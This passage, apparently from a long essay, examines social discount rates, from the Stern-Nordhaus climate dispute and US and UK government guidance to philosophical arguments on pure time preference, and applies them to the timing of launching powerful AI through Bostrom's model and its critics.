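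A second premise is that markets do not cover the relevant dates. Millner and Heal note that the longest government bonds typically run for 30 years, so there is no direct price for a safe benefit in a century's time. Property prices provide some indirect evidence. In Britain and Singapore, buyers can own a home outright or buy a long lease. By comparing the price of outright ownership with that of a 100-year lease, economists have worked out what buyers will pay for the use of a home more than a century from now. The implied discount rate is about 2.6%, although property returns about 6% a year on average. This weakens the premise a little. It is a bigger problem for the descriptive approach as governments have practised it, because applying the average return to every date would greatly undervalue the far future. But homes carry risks of their own, so their prices cannot supply a rate for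 everything else.

The third premise is that behaviour does not reveal moral judgement. People can borrow on credit cards at 20% without believing that a child born next year matters less than one born today. That seems right, and the life-saving surveys by Cropper and Frederick show how differently people answer when the question changes. But if behaviour cannot supply the rate, something else must, and moral reasoning has produced several candidates, some of which Nordhaus lists. Under one principle, each generation should leave at least as much capital as it inherited, counting nature and knowledge as well as machines. Under another, society should do the most for its poorest generation. Since later generations will probably be richer, people today should then consume more and leave less to their successors.

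Nordhaus adds that Stern's principles would affect far more than climate policy. If governments applied them to the whole economy, the world's net saving rate would almost double and people would have to cut their consumption by about 14%, or $6 trillion a year. They would do this for much richer descendants. On Stern's own projections, average consumption per person will rise from about $7,600 to $94,000 by 2200, or to $81,000 in the severe climate scenario. A government could avoid these cuts by using the low discount rate for climate policy alone, but Nordhaus argues that it would then be more honest to set a direct limit on warming and defend that.

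In the dispute over climate discounting, one side was right that market returns show what the money spent on a climate policy could have earned elsewhere, and the other was right that those returns don't show how much the people who benefit from the policy ought to count. To get from either point to a single discount rate, an economist needs assumptions that the other side can reasonably reject. Whether pure time preference is morally defensible is a separate question.

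### What the experts recommend

Economists agree more about the final rate than this history suggests. *Discounting Disentangled* (Drupp, Freeman and colleagues, 2018) surveyed more than 200 experts on discounting. The median recommendation for a risk-free social discount rate was 2%, and more than three quarters of the experts found 2% acceptable. In the 2015 version of the paper, individual recommendations range from 0% to 10%, but over 90% of respondents would accept some rate between 1% and 3%. Stern's 1.4% falls within that range and Nordhaus's 5.5% does not, although the comparison is a little unfair to Nordhaus because his figure includes a reward for risk.

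The experts agreed much less about how to arrive at a discount rate. Their median rate of pure time preference was 0.5%, and the most common answer was zero. Most recommended a discount rate different from the one their own answers would give under the simple Ramsey rule. Many wanted governments to take more account of uncertainty, the rising value of scarce things such as unspoilt nature, and other ethical approaches.

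Nesje, Freeman and colleagues extended the survey to philosophers, who might be expected to side with Stern. Their main result is the title of the published article, *Philosophers and economists agree on climate policy paths but for different reasons*. This is encouraging for anyone who needs a decision soon, but the agreement is less stable than it looks, because people who support the same policy for different reasons may disagree when the facts change. If growth slowed sharply, those who discount because future people will be rich would lower their rate, while those who discount out of impatience would not.

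Expert agreement also has limited authority on discount rates, because economists know more than voters about growth and bond yields but have no special standing on how much a grandchild's wellbeing should count. The surveys are good evidence of which rates are technically reasonable, but weaker evidence of which rate a society should choose.

### What governments use

The United States has changed its official discount rate twice in three years. Circular A-4, the 2003 guidance that federal agencies follow when they weigh the costs and benefits of regulations, sets two rates. According to the American Action Forum, a think tank, 3% represents society's time preference and 7% the average pre-tax return on private capital. In April 2023 the Office of Management and Budget proposed replacing both with 1.7%. The final version that November set 2.0%. According to the law firm Bergeson & Campbell,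 it dropped the 7% rate and let the 2% rate fall gradually to 1.1% for effects in the distant future.

*Comparing the Draft and Final Circular A-4* reports that the new rate applied to proposed rules from 1 March 2024, but that the Office rescinded it in February 2025 and reinstated the 2003 circular. President Trump had required the reversal in an executive order, which EDGI's *Changes to EPA's COBRA Tool Have Major Implications for Climate Policy* quotes. Two months later, Vought (2025), in *Rescission and Reinstatement of Circular No. A-94*, replaced the guidance on federal spending programmes with the 1992 version, whose standard rate is 7%.

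The method behind the 2023 change was largely descriptive, so the change doesn't show that Stern's ethics prevailed. Interest rates had fallen since 2003, and a market-based discount rate fell with them. Even the American Action Forum, which had concerns about the proposal, described the new figure as essentially an update of a decades-old calculation.

Britain, by contrast, builds its discount rate from the Ramsey rule. Until 2003, HM Treasury based the rate on what money would earn in the private sector. The current rate is 3.5% for the first 30 years, then 3.0% until year 75 and 2.5% until year 125. It declines because the Ramsey rule's inputs, such as growth, are uncertain so far ahead. The 1.5% rate for health declines in the same way, to about 1.1%. The Stern Review still has some influence on the guidance. When a project's effects last more than 50 years, HM Treasury tells officials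 to repeat the calculation with no pure time preference and explain the difference. This raises the weight of a benefit in 100 years from about 5% to nearly 8%.

That guidance may soon change if the Treasury accepts advice from Freeman and Groom. They recommend a starting rate of 3%, made up of 2% for time and 1% for risk. They reached the 2% by comparing a Ramsey calculation, which gave 1.875%, with bond yields, survey answers and other countries' rules. The ethical and market methods, which gave very different rates in 2006, now give almost the same rate for safe benefits. Freeman and Groom would also drop the extra test that leaves out pure time preference, and have officials show what each generation gains and loses before discounting.

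The table applies these rates to the same $1 trillion of damage, ten years away and a hundred years away.

| Discount rate | Damage in 10 years counts today as | Damage in 100 years counts today as |
|---|---|---|
| Stern, 1.4% | $870 billion | $249 billion |
| Median expert, 2% | $820 billion | $138 billion |
| US circular, lower rate, 3% | $744 billion | $52 billion |
| UK Treasury, 3.5% falling to 2.5% | $709 billion | $51 billion |
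| Nordhaus, 5.5% | $585 billion | $4.7 billion |
| US circular, higher rate, 7% | $508 billion | $1.2 billion |

An American agency that follows the 2003 circular can report two values for the same distant harm, with one more than forty times as large as the other.

### How far the lessons apply to AI

Parts of the climate method carry over directly to AI, though the rest fits less well. A state that publishes an analysis of the pace of AI should give ρ, η and expected growth separately, and should apply the same η to a delay in AI as to taxes and welfare. Market returns also matter, because a government that pays for a slowdown gives up other uses of the money.

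A discount rate is a tool for small changes. Governments use it to value an extra dollar in, say, 20 years, given how rich people will be by then. Powerful AI could change how rich they will be. If a successful launch raised growth to 10% a year, people would consume 6.7 times as much after 20 years as they do now. If waiting kept growth at 2%, they would consume 1.5 times as much. With η at 1, an extra dollar would then do 15% as much good as one today after a launch, and 67% as much without one. A government cannot use the discount rate to decide about the launch when the rate depends on that decision. Freeman and Groom recognise this problem for large public projects that might alter the economy's growth, and recommend a full analysis of people's welfare instead of a standard rate. For AI, that would mean describing each possible future and comparing how well people live in it.

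The worst outcome from AI also differs from the worst outcome in the climate debate. Even in Stern's severe scenario, people in 2200 are about ten times richer than people today, so Nordhaus could ask whether the present should make sacrifices for them. If AI caused human extinction, there would be no richer descendants, and their wealth could not be a reason for discounting. Beard and Kaczmarek argue that the discount rate should include only the background risk of extinction, which the decision does not affect, and that any risk the decision creates should be counted as a cost.

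It is easy to make the mistake of including a plan's own extinction risk in the discount rate used to judge it, and doing so would favour recklessness. With Stern's yearly extinction risk of 0.1%, wellbeing in 100 years keeps about 90% of its weight. If a developer's plan raised that risk to 2% a year and an analyst put the new figure into the discount rate, wellbeing in 100 years would keep only 13%. The analysis would therefore give less weight to long-term damage when a plan was more dangerous.

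British practice may offer a better model for disasters that leave survivors. Freeman and Groom recommend a discount rate of only 1.5% for projects that protect society in its worst moments, such as pandemic preparation, because help is worth most when people are poorest. Research that made a severe but survivable AI accident less likely would seem to qualify for this rate.

The choice between Stern's and Nordhaus's discount rates matters far less if powerful AI arrives soon. Stern's rate gives damage 100 years away 53 times as much weight as Nordhaus's does, but it gives damage ten years away only one and a half times as much. People who hold the impersonal view are an exception, because they also count the later centuries that an early extinction would destroy.

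Finally, in the climate debate, people today would give up some consumption so that later generations suffer less, whereas with AI, people now alive could die because of either delay or haste. Even a government that accepted Marglin's axiom and answered only to its present citizens would have to choose between those who cannot wait and those who are afraid of going too fast.

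## Is it defensible to count later wellbeing for less?

If pure time preference is defensible, a government choosing the pace of AI has to give impatience some weight. Otherwise, it can ignore impatience and deal only with disagreements about risk and fairness. Nearly all philosophers think the rate of pure time preference should be zero, but there are serious arguments against this view.

### The case for a zero rate

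The philosopher Henry Sidgwick argued in *The Methods of Ethics* that when people live makes no difference to the value of their happiness, except that people today are less certain how their actions will affect posterity. In 1928 the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey, whose paper on saving gave rise to the Ramsey rule, called discounting later enjoyments "ethically indefensible" and blamed it on weak imagination. He may not have held this view consistently, since Beard and Kaczmarek quote another passage in which he wrote, "I apply my perspective not merely to space but also to time."

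In *Energy Policy and the Further Future* (1983), Derek Parfit argued against the widespread belief that policymakers may care less about the remote effects of their choices. In *Against the Social Discount Rate* (1992), he and the economist Tyler Cowen imagine someone who learns at 21 that they will soon die of cancer because Cleopatra once wanted more dessert. At a pure time preference of only 1% a year, one death in Cleopatra's time would outweigh 700 million deaths today.

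The principle behind the example is that when people live is not a morally relevant difference between them. The philosopher Andreas Mogensen quotes Simon Caney's version of it in *'The only ethical argument for positive 𝛿'?* (δ is another symbol for ρ). Caney argues that being born later does not make anyone less deserving or their needs less pressing, so it should not reduce what they are entitled to. Philosophers who reject utilitarianism, such as Caney and John Rawls, also see no grounds for pure time preference.

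Defenders of a zero rate do not deny that a later benefit is often worth less. They think the usual reasons have nothing to do with the date, and that an analyst should count each one separately:

- **Uncertainty.** Distant forecasts are often less reliable, but not always. Millner and Heal give the half-life of spent nuclear fuel as roughly 160,000 years, so a forecast that the fuel will still be dangerous in 2500 is safer than most forecasts about next year's economy. An analyst should use the probability of each effect. Someone who has already put the chance of a benefit at 80% and then adds a percentage point to the discount rate for uncertainty has counted the same doubt twice.
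- **Growth.** The ηg term of the Ramsey rule already allows for people getting richer. Parfit objected that even this term is too crude when it covers a whole generation, because some people in 2100 will be poor, and having rich contemporaries does not make their poverty matter less. Beard and Kaczmarek reply that those rich contemporaries will be better placed to help them than anyone is now.
- **Opportunity cost.** The return that money could earn elsewhere is a reason to compare a policy with other investments, but it has no bearing on how much a life in 2100 is worth, and no fund can compensate someone who has died.

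### How much a zero rate could ask of people now

Suppose everyone in a country consumes £20,000 a year. For one year only, they can invest part of that, and each pound invested will give their successors an extra 3p to consume every year, for as long as there are people. Assume that η is 1, so that halving anyone's consumption reduces their wellbeing by the same amount, however rich they are.

| Share of the year's consumption invested | Left to live on that year | Extra consumption in each later year | Years until the gains outweigh the loss |
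|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | £10,000 | £300 | 47 |
| 90% | £2,000 | £540 | 87 |
| 99% | £200 | £594 | 158 |

If the discount rate is zero and the future never ends, all three sacrifices are worthwhile. Investing 99% is also better than investing 90%, because the later gains outweigh the extra hardship after about 880 years. For any sacrifice short of giving up everything, giving up a little more would be better.

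Discounting limits how much a permanent gain can count for. At 3% a year, the same gain every year forever counts for as much as 33 years of that gain undiscounted (1 ÷ 0.03), which is too few to justify any of the three sacrifices.

The economist Kenneth Arrow drew this objection from the work of his colleague Tjalling Koopmans. Mogensen reports Arrow's calculation that, without pure time preference, people should save at least two thirds of their income. Arrow called this "an incredible and unacceptable strain on the present generation". The figure follows from the Ramsey rule if savings always earn the same return. With ρ at zero, the return equals ηg under the best plan. Consumption growth, g, is the return multiplied by the share of income saved, so the best share to save is 1/η. That share is all income at Stern's η of 1, two thirds when η is 1.5, and half when η is 2.

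A higher η therefore makes the conclusion less extreme, and so do some assumptions about technical progress. Parfit gave a more direct answer in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). People who recoil from Arrow's figure think there is a limit to what one generation must give up for others, and they can hold that view without treating later wellbeing as less important.

Parfit was right about this, because a discount rate is a bad substitute for a limit on sacrifice. At 1.5%, a yearly gain that lasts forever counts as much as 67 undiscounted years of it, so people in the example would still have to give up half of a year's consumption. The same rate gives a life in 500 years 1/1,710 of the weight of a life today, even if someone could save that future life by giving up almost nothing now.

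The problem also arises between people alive at the same time. A well-paid dentist who gave strangers' wellbeing as much weight as her own would have to send most of her salary to people in extreme poverty. Most people conclude that morality allows her to keep some of her money, and few infer that the poor matter less the further away they live.

### Ranking futures that never end

Koopmans and Peter Diamond found a more technical difficulty in the 1960s. If the future is infinite, each possible future can be described by an endless list of every generation's wellbeing, in order. An impartial ranking of these lists should not depend on which generation gets which level of wellbeing. It should also satisfy a version of the Pareto principle, under which a future is better if one generation gains and none loses.

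These two requirements can conflict. In one future, generations alternate without end between good lives and bad ones. A second future is the same except that the second generation also has a good life. By the Pareto principle, the second future is better. But both contain infinitely many good generations and infinitely many bad ones, so rearranging who lives when can turn one future into the other. A fully impartial judge would have to call them equal.

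A much weaker kind of impartiality requires only that the ranking stay the same when two generations swap places. Diamond (1965) showed that no ranking can meet even this condition and the Pareto principle if it must also compare every pair of futures and never jump in response to tiny changes in wellbeing. A positive discount rate removes the difficulty because it makes the total finite.

That is a real drawback of impartiality, but it only weakly supports discounting as governments practise it. Any positive rate would avoid the problem, even a billionth of a percent, so the theorem gives no reason to choose 1.5%. One can also avoid discounting by accepting that some pairs of futures may not be comparable. Ramsey did without discounting by adding up how far each generation falls short of "bliss", the point at which more consumption no longer makes anyone happier. Under suitable conditions,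 that total is finite.

The most practical reply is that humanity will not last for ever. If there is some chance of extinction every year, the expected total of wellbeing can be finite even without pure time preference. In Growiec and Prettner's model this requires (1 − M)(1 + n) to be less than 1, where M is the yearly chance of extinction and n is population growth. With M at 0.1%, the condition holds if long-run population growth stays below about 0.1% a year, as it surely will on a finite planet.

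### Duties to people who are near in time

Mogensen thinks Caney's argument overlooks that a man may care more about his wife than about a stranger without believing that the stranger has a lower moral status. In the same way, people alive now might have stronger duties to their children than to their great-great-grandchildren, even though everyone's wellbeing is equally valuable. Mogensen calls this discounting for kinship.

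One of Parfit's two objections to the idea was that special relationships make no difference when someone inflicts grave harm. Mogensen finds this hard to believe, since most people would think it worse to divert a runaway tram towards one's own child than towards a stranger.

Parfit's other objection is stronger. Kinship gives descendants extra weight beyond what people owe any stranger, so even if the extra fades to nothing, a descendant should never count for less than a stranger does today. At a constant discount rate of 1.5% a year, people would have to value a gain for one person now above an equal gain for each of 1,710 descendants in 500 years. They could justify that only if they also valued one of their own above 1,710 living strangers, which Mogensen considers excessive. He suggests a descendant's weight should never fall below 1/500, so the rate must decline over time. A declining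 rate means later governments may overturn earlier plans, but Mogensen accepts this because later generations have different relatives.

Kinship gives a British taxpayer no more reason to favour people living in Bangladesh now than people who will live there in 2100. Mogensen responds by asking what humanity as a whole has reason to do. Suppose Hiroko and Nadezhda can save two of three drowning people, but only by working together. The three are Hiroko's son, Nadezhda's daughter, and a stranger to both women. Neither woman has a reason of her own to prefer saving both children to saving her own child and the stranger, but together they plainly should save both children. Likewise, everyone alive now might together have most reason to favour the next generation, which consists of their children. Mogensen thinks this approach suits problems that need international coordination, including the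 risks from AI. He leaves open whether "the world community now" is the kind of thing that can have reasons.

Even if kinship can justify counting later wellbeing for less, it is little help in deciding the pace of AI, because most of the people who would wait through a ten-year delay are already alive. A woman's relationship to her son does not weaken between his thirtieth and fortieth birthdays, so kinship gives her no reason to discount the later year. Kinship also leaves Arrow's problem unsolved, as Mogensen admits, because an enormous future population can still outweigh the present even at a weight of 1/500.

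Harry Lloyd (2021), in *Time discounting, consistency, and special obligations*, defends the stronger claim that nearness in time itself increases the duty to save people. He imagines a woman in a bunker with two missiles that will fire automatically. One will kill 5,000 people in five days, the other 6,000 people in seventy years, and she can disarm only one. Many of the people Lloyd asked would disarm the first. That choice is consistent with any discount rate above about 0.26% a year, so even those who share the intuition need not accept a rate as high as 1.5%.

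Lloyd also disputes the usual reading of Shane Frederick's survey, in which most people judged a death next year and a death in a century equally bad, because two deaths can be equally bad even if the duty to prevent one is stronger. When Frederick asked how many lives a programme would have to save 100 years from now to match 100 lives saved this year, the median answer was 324, which implies a discount rate of about 1.2% a year. Frederick suspected that the question prompted people to discount. The evidence suggests that many people feel inclined to favour the present, but it does not establish how strongly or whether they should resist the inclination.

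Lloyd explains the pull by pointing out that contemporaries can affect much the same part of the future and therefore share responsibility for it. Beard and Kaczmarek reply with the case of George, who can rescue either his ex-wife or his daughter from a fire. He shares more responsibilities with his ex-wife, since both have duties to the children, yet he should obviously save his daughter.

Beard and Kaczmarek base their own argument for discounting on the fact that causes only run forwards. In their example, injured miners lie in two shafts, and rescuers can crawl from shaft A to shaft B but not back. Rescuers in either shaft can help the miners in B, but only those in A can help the miners in A. Rescuers in A should therefore attend to A first. Similarly, only living people can help the living, while future people will have their own contemporaries to help them.

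This is the most persuasive of these arguments for ordinary problems such as poverty or disease, but it assumes there will be people later who can help. If an AI catastrophe killed everyone in 2040, nobody in 2060 could undo it, so only people alive before the catastrophe, such as those in 2035, could help. Beard and Kaczmarek themselves conclude that a preference for the present probably does not weaken the case for reducing such risks.

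The philosopher Joseph Heath also argues that people's relationship with time can justify discounting. One of his critics, Christian Tarsney, concludes in *Does a discount rate measure the costs of climate change?* (2017) that discount rates are at best a poor proxy for the moral considerations they stand for. That seems right about kinship and shared responsibility. Where these matter, a government can weigh them openly, without using a discount rate that also reduces the weight of everything else.

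### The chance that nobody will be there

Most philosophers who reject pure time preference still accept one reason to give later wellbeing less weight: there may be nobody alive to enjoy it. Stern's 0.1% allows for this risk. If there is a constant 0.1% risk of extinction each year, the chance that humanity still exists in t years is 0.999^t.

| Years ahead | Weight at a 0.1% extinction hazard | Weight at a pure time preference of 1.5% |
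|---|---|---|
| 10 | 99% | 86% |
| 100 | 90% | 23% |
| 500 | 61% | 0.06% |
| 1,000 | 37% | 0.00003% |

At an extinction risk of 0.1% a year, humanity would survive for another 1,000 years on average (1 ÷ 0.001). That risk is higher than it looks. Beard and Kaczmarek cite a calculation that, at this level today, a person would be more likely to die in an extinction event than in a car crash.

Parfit would have kept even the risk of extinction out of the discount rate and treated it as one more probability. The arithmetic is the same either way. Beard and Kaczmarek prefer to include it in the rate because the risk builds up over time, and extinction in one century eliminates all wellbeing in later centuries, however safe those centuries would have been.

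Someone who cares only about people now alive would also discount for a hazard rather than out of impatience, but the hazard would be the ordinary human death rate, about 0.8% a year. Benefits that arrive after all of those people have died would not count. If that rate is constant, a benefit in ten years keeps about 92% of its weight and one in fifty years about 67%.

### When the decision changes the hazard

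Stern's 0.1% rate covers only dangers that climate policy would not affect. The pace of AI deployment, however, may change the danger in later years, so an analyst cannot use the same constant rate for every option.

Holding the yearly risk of extinction constant leaves out deployment's effect on later risk, which can be the strongest reason to deploy or not to. Suppose the risk is 0.1% a year, so humanity can expect 1,000 more years. Deploying a powerful system carries a one-off 5% chance of extinction, but if it goes well, the system helps to prevent pandemics and wars, and the yearly risk halves to 0.05%. An analyst who keeps the risk at 0.1% will compare 950 expected years with deployment (95% of 1,000) to 1,000 without it, and advise against deploying. But survivors of the deployment could expect 2,000 years, so the correct figure is 1,900. If the system instead made the world less stable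 and doubled the yearly risk to 0.2%, the correct figure would be 475.

Growiec and Prettner argue that people who come to fear extinction more will also become more impatient, and so less willing to invest in preventing it. If the hazard after this year is 0.1% a year, humanity can expect another 1,000 years, and a safety programme that removes a one-off 1% chance of extinction this year saves ten expected years. If the later hazard is 2% a year, humanity can expect only 50 more years, and the programme saves six months.

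They allow that people would still support a measure they believed would lower the hazard itself, such as pausing the development of dangerous capabilities. If a programme permanently halved a 2% hazard, the expected future would double from 50 years to 100. Most AI safety policy aims at a lasting reduction, so this exception is broad. The paradox applies mainly to people who think the danger will stay high whatever anyone does.

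### Impatience about one's own life

A man who spends his savings at 40 and is poor at 70 harms only himself. Arthur Pigou, an economist of Ramsey's time, blamed such choices on a defective "telescopic faculty". Lloyd cites experiments in which people imagine future pleasures and pains as fainter than present ones. But liberal states let adults make mistakes about their own lives, so they have some reason to respect this man's impatience even if Pigou was right.

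That respect does not extend to discounting other people's lives. Suppose a girl will be born in 25 years and will need a treatment at age ten. A planner who discounts at 3% per calendar year gives her treatment a weight of 0.36. If she turns out to be as impatient as the planner assumes, she will value a benefit at age ten at 0.74 of the same benefit at birth. The remaining factor of 0.48 applies only because she will be born in 25 years rather than today. She would never have chosen that reduction, and other people's impatience about their own lives cannot justify it.

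Discounting wellbeing by calendar date also affects people who are already alive. Crooked Timber's *"Future generations" are already here* (2012) points out that at a 3% rate, with 25 years between generations, the lifetime wellbeing of people over 50 counts twice as much as their children's and four times as much as their grandchildren's. Maya Eden's *The Cross-Sectional Implications of the Social Discount Rate* argues that setting the broader social discount rate below the market interest rate makes sense only if shifting consumption from the old to the young would be good. A government that chooses a rate therefore takes a position on how to treat its older and younger citizens today.

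People's impatience in their own lives is not a good guide to what they want for others. Lloyd cites one survey in which people who were more impatient for themselves discounted the future less in public policy, and another that found no link between private impatience and support for policies that help the future.

Citizens might still vote for a government that discounts other people's lives. Parfit granted that a democratic government may have to follow its voters, but he saw this as a separate question from whether the voters are right. A citizen deciding how to vote cannot appeal to the result of the vote to settle whether discounting is right.

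A state has some reason to listen to people who would accept more risk from AI for an earlier cure, since their own lives are at stake. But it cannot give each citizen a separate launch date, so bringing the date forward for an impatient man also exposes his patient neighbour and her baby to the added risk.

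## Does impatience favour faster or slower AI?

Impatience can favour faster or slower deployment. An impatient person wants better medicine and a more comfortable life soon, which is a reason to hurry. But much of the benefit that a successful launch could bring to people now alive is extra years of life in the distant future. Someone who gives those years little weight has less reason to risk their life for them by launching early. Which effect is stronger depends mainly on how much better life would be after the launch and how quickly safety research reduces the danger.

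### The best date in Bostrom's model

Bostrom's timing model adds the option of waiting to his comparison of launching now with never launching. Before the launch, everyone has the same yearly chance of dying, m0, set at 1/40, which gives people 40 more years on average. A successful launch lowers this chance to m1, set at 1/1,400, roughly the death rate of healthy 20-year-olds. A failed launch kills everyone immediately.

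The chance of failure is p0 if the launch happens today. Safety research then lowers it at a steady rate r, so after t years it is p0·e^(−rt). With pure time preference ρ, the value of launching in year t is:

value = (1 − e^(−(m0+ρ)t)) / (m0+ρ) + e^(−(m0+ρ)t) × (1 − p0·e^(−rt)) / (m1+ρ)

The first part is the ordinary life a person enjoys while waiting. The second is the life they can expect afterwards, which they get only if they survive until the launch and the launch succeeds. Mortality (m0) and impatience (ρ) appear as a sum because both reduce the weight of a later year.

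To find the ideal launch date, consider someone deciding whether to wait a little longer. Write P for the risk of launching at that moment and V for the value of life after a successful launch, which is 1/(m1+ρ). Waiting provides ordinary life, at a rate of one year per year, and a safety gain of r × P × V. It costs (m0+ρ) × (1−P) × V, because the person may die first and because a later benefit counts for less. The best moment to launch is when the gain and the cost are equal:

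1 + rPV = (m0+ρ)(1−P)V

Solving for P gives the risk at which the person would launch:

P = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + ρ + r)

The risk falls to that level at the ideal launch date, t*:

t* = (1/r) × ln[p0(m0+ρ+r) / (m0−m1)]

If today's risk is already lower than P, the person should launch immediately.

Suppose the risk is 50% today and falls by 10% a year, which makes r about 0.105. A person with no pure time preference would wait 9.4 years, until the risk was 18.6%. Waiting raises their average remaining life from 700 years to about 910. Someone with a ρ of 3% would wait 11.3 years, until the risk was 15.1%, so impatience delays the launch by about two years in this version of the model.

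Discounting shrinks the distant benefit far more than the life already at stake. At a discount rate (ρ) of zero, a successful launch is worth 1,400 years and ordinary life 40, so the benefit is 35 times as large as what the person risks. At 3%, the two are worth about 33 and 18 years, so the benefit is less than twice as large.

### A better life after the launch

So far, a year after the launch has been exactly as good as a year before it. Bostrom then lets it be better. If it is k times as good, V becomes k/(m1+ρ), and the equation in his Appendix C gives:

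P = [m0 + ρ − (m1+ρ)/k] / (m0 + ρ + r)

With k at 2, impatience now brings the launch forward. The patient person's date hardly changes, at 9.2 years, but the date for someone with a ρ of 3% falls to 6.7 years. The table gives the ideal launch date in years for the same starting risk and rate of safety progress.

| Quality of life after launch (k) | ρ = 0% | ρ = 1.5% | ρ = 3% | ρ = 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
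| The same (1) | 9.4 | 10.4 | 11.3 | 12.5 |
| Twice as good (2) | 9.2 | 7.7 | 6.7 | 5.7 |
| Ten times as good (10) | 9.1 | 6.0 | 4.1 | 2.4 |

The change comes from how life during the wait compares with life after launch. When k is 1, people lose nothing in quality by living another ordinary year, but when k is 2, they spend that year in the worse of two worlds, which an impatient person minds more. At a launch risk of 18.6%, if k is 1, someone with a ρ of 3% gains 1.64 discounted years and loses 1.46 for each year of waiting, so they keep waiting. If k is 2, they gain 2.28 and lose 2.91, so they would already have launched.

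Bostrom notes that the effect reverses once the difference in quality is large enough, without saying how large. The answer follows from his equation. A small increase in ρ adds (1 − 1/k) times that amount to the top of the fraction and the full amount to the bottom. P therefore rises, and the launch comes sooner, if (1 − 1/k) is greater than P. This is true whenever:

k > 1 + (m0 − m1)/r

In the example, the switching point is 1 + 0.0243/0.105, or about 1.23. If life after the launch is 23% better, the ideal launch date is 9.3 years away, whatever a person's discount rate. If the improvement is larger, more impatient people prefer an earlier launch. Most people who expect superintelligence to end disease and poverty would presumably expect a larger improvement, so for them impatience would favour launching sooner.

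The switching point depends heavily on safety progress, but not on ρ or today's risk. In the next table, today's risk is still 50%.

| Yearly fall in risk | Ideal date, ρ = 0%, k = 1 | Ideal date, ρ = 3%, k = 1 | Ideal date, ρ = 3%, k = 2 | Switching point for k |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | now | 29 years | now | 3.42 |
| 10% | 9.4 years | 11.3 years | 6.7 years | 1.23 |
| 50% | 3.9 years | 3.9 years | 3.2 years | 1.04 |
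| 90% | 1.7 years | 1.7 years | 1.5 years | 1.01 |

The discount rate hardly matters when safety research is very productive, because everyone waits only a short time, but it can determine the choice when research is slow. In the first row, the patient person launches at once because waiting achieves so little, while the impatient one waits 29 years for the risk to fall from 50% to 37%. By then, more than half of the people alive today would have died. Bostrom lists people with high discount rates among those who should prefer an early launch, but this holds only above the switching point.

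Launching a few years from the ideal date loses little value. Someone with a ρ of 3% and a k of 2 prefers a launch after 6.7 years, but would lose only 1.4% of the total value if it came after 9.4 years. They would lose 18% if it came immediately. These figures assume a date fixed in advance and a well-run delay. They don't cover a launch that depends on safety tests, or a badly run pause, which could itself do harm.

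### What critics dispute

The 97% threshold, the paper's most quoted number, is easy to misread because it assumes that people cannot wait. If they can, and the risk falls by 10% a year, a patient person facing a 97% risk would wait nearly 16 years, until the risk was 18.6%. Häggström objects that Bostrom's calculations sometimes favour launching immediately at a risk as high as 95%. For a patient person with k = 1, this happens only if safety research lowers the risk by less than about 0.06% a year.

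Another objection is that the formula counts years of life but ignores who receives them. In a footnote, Bostrom allows the risk percentage to stand for the expected share of humanity that dies. One reader pointed out that a 97% chance of killing everyone would then be equivalent to killing 97% of people for certain so that the rest could live for 1,400 years. The average lifespan is the same in both cases, yet hardly anyone would accept the second. A government that used the formula would therefore need a separate rule against sacrificing some people for others.

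Several readers also called the figure of 1,400 years arbitrary, but a larger figure would barely change the patient person's launch date. Even if nobody ever died after a successful launch, the date would move only from 9.4 years away to 9.1, because a longer life is also worth more care in reaching it. One reader was therefore wrong to think that a million years would have made an immediate launch best in all but extreme cases. A much smaller benefit would change the date more. If success added only 20 years to people's lives, the date would be 19.5 years away.

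Ordinary medicine might extend life without superintelligence, and critics complained that the paper gives no probability for this. Bostrom accepts that a breakthrough against ageing could justify a much longer delay, but he expects one mainly if advanced AI is still decades away. Once people are no longer in danger of dying soon, impatience becomes the main reason to hurry. If medicine had already lowered the yearly chance of death to 1/1,400, and life after the launch would be twice as good, the simple formula would give a launch date 47 years away for a patient person and 14 years away for someone with a ρ of 3%.

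A failed launch might also be worse than death. Some readers worried that a few people would use AI to control everyone else permanently. If failure were as bad as success is good, the highest risk of failure at which launching now beats never launching would fall from 97% to 49%. The patient person would wait about 16 years instead of 9.4.

The most common criticism was that the model leaves out future people. One reader tested how much this mattered by supposing that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for later generations. In the example above, that moves the launch date from 9.4 years to nearly 20 and lowers the risk at launch from 19% to 6%. This fairly modest concern for future people has a larger effect than any of the discount rates in the first table.

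Bostrom replied that he would not defend the person-affecting view as correct all things considered. He thought it might be one part of a more complex view, and that philosophers can usefully study the parts separately. Häggström regards the paper's stated restriction to existing people as a way of avoiding responsibility for a reckless conclusion, and thinks Bostrom should answer for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave the impersonal one for later. Studying one view at a time is normal in philosophy, and the paper is open about doing so. But its abstract compares developing superintelligence to risky surgery for a fatal condition, which many readers will take as advice.

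That comparison also leaves out consent. A patient agrees to their own operation, whereas a launch would endanger people who had refused. Häggström asks for informed consent from a solid majority of the world's population, but not from everyone, since requiring that would amount to a ban. He also doubts that most people would accept even a 1% chance of dying in an AI catastrophe for the prospect of living to 1,000. Bostrom does consider people's concern for their relatives, but he expects the wishes of the old for the young and of the young for the old to roughly cancel out. He may be right, but the objection about consent would remain.

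### If future generations count

In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), Bostrom took the impersonal view and put safety before speed. Advanced technology could let an enormous population live good lives throughout the reachable universe. Each year of delay loses some of those lives, but extinction would lose all of them, so he concluded that utilitarians should maximise the chance that this future ever happens rather than try to bring it about sooner.

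Suppose this future would last a billion years and be equally good throughout. A year's delay would then lose a billionth of its value, while lowering the chance of extinction by one percentage point would save a hundredth of its value in expectation. That reduction in risk would be worth a delay of up to ten million years.

This reasoning seems to prove too much, because it would also justify a delay of 1,000 years to lower the chance of extinction by one in a million. Everyone now alive would die without the benefits of the technology, and so would some forty generations after them. In a 2016 book, Häggström said he was uneasy about politicians taking literally a similar calculation by Bostrom, which valued a reduction in risk of one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. He now says the same about the 2026 paper, although it supports speed and the earlier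 work supported caution.

Parfit's reply to Arrow would help here too, since people can owe posterity a great deal without owing it everything. Even without that reply, the argument justifies enormous delays only if waiting is safe. Suppose humanity faces a 0.1% yearly risk of extinction from other causes until the launch. Cutting the launch risk from 10% to 9% is then worth a delay of only 11 years, because a longer wait would add more risk than it removed. The size of the future makes no difference, since the same future is at stake whether the launch comes early or late.

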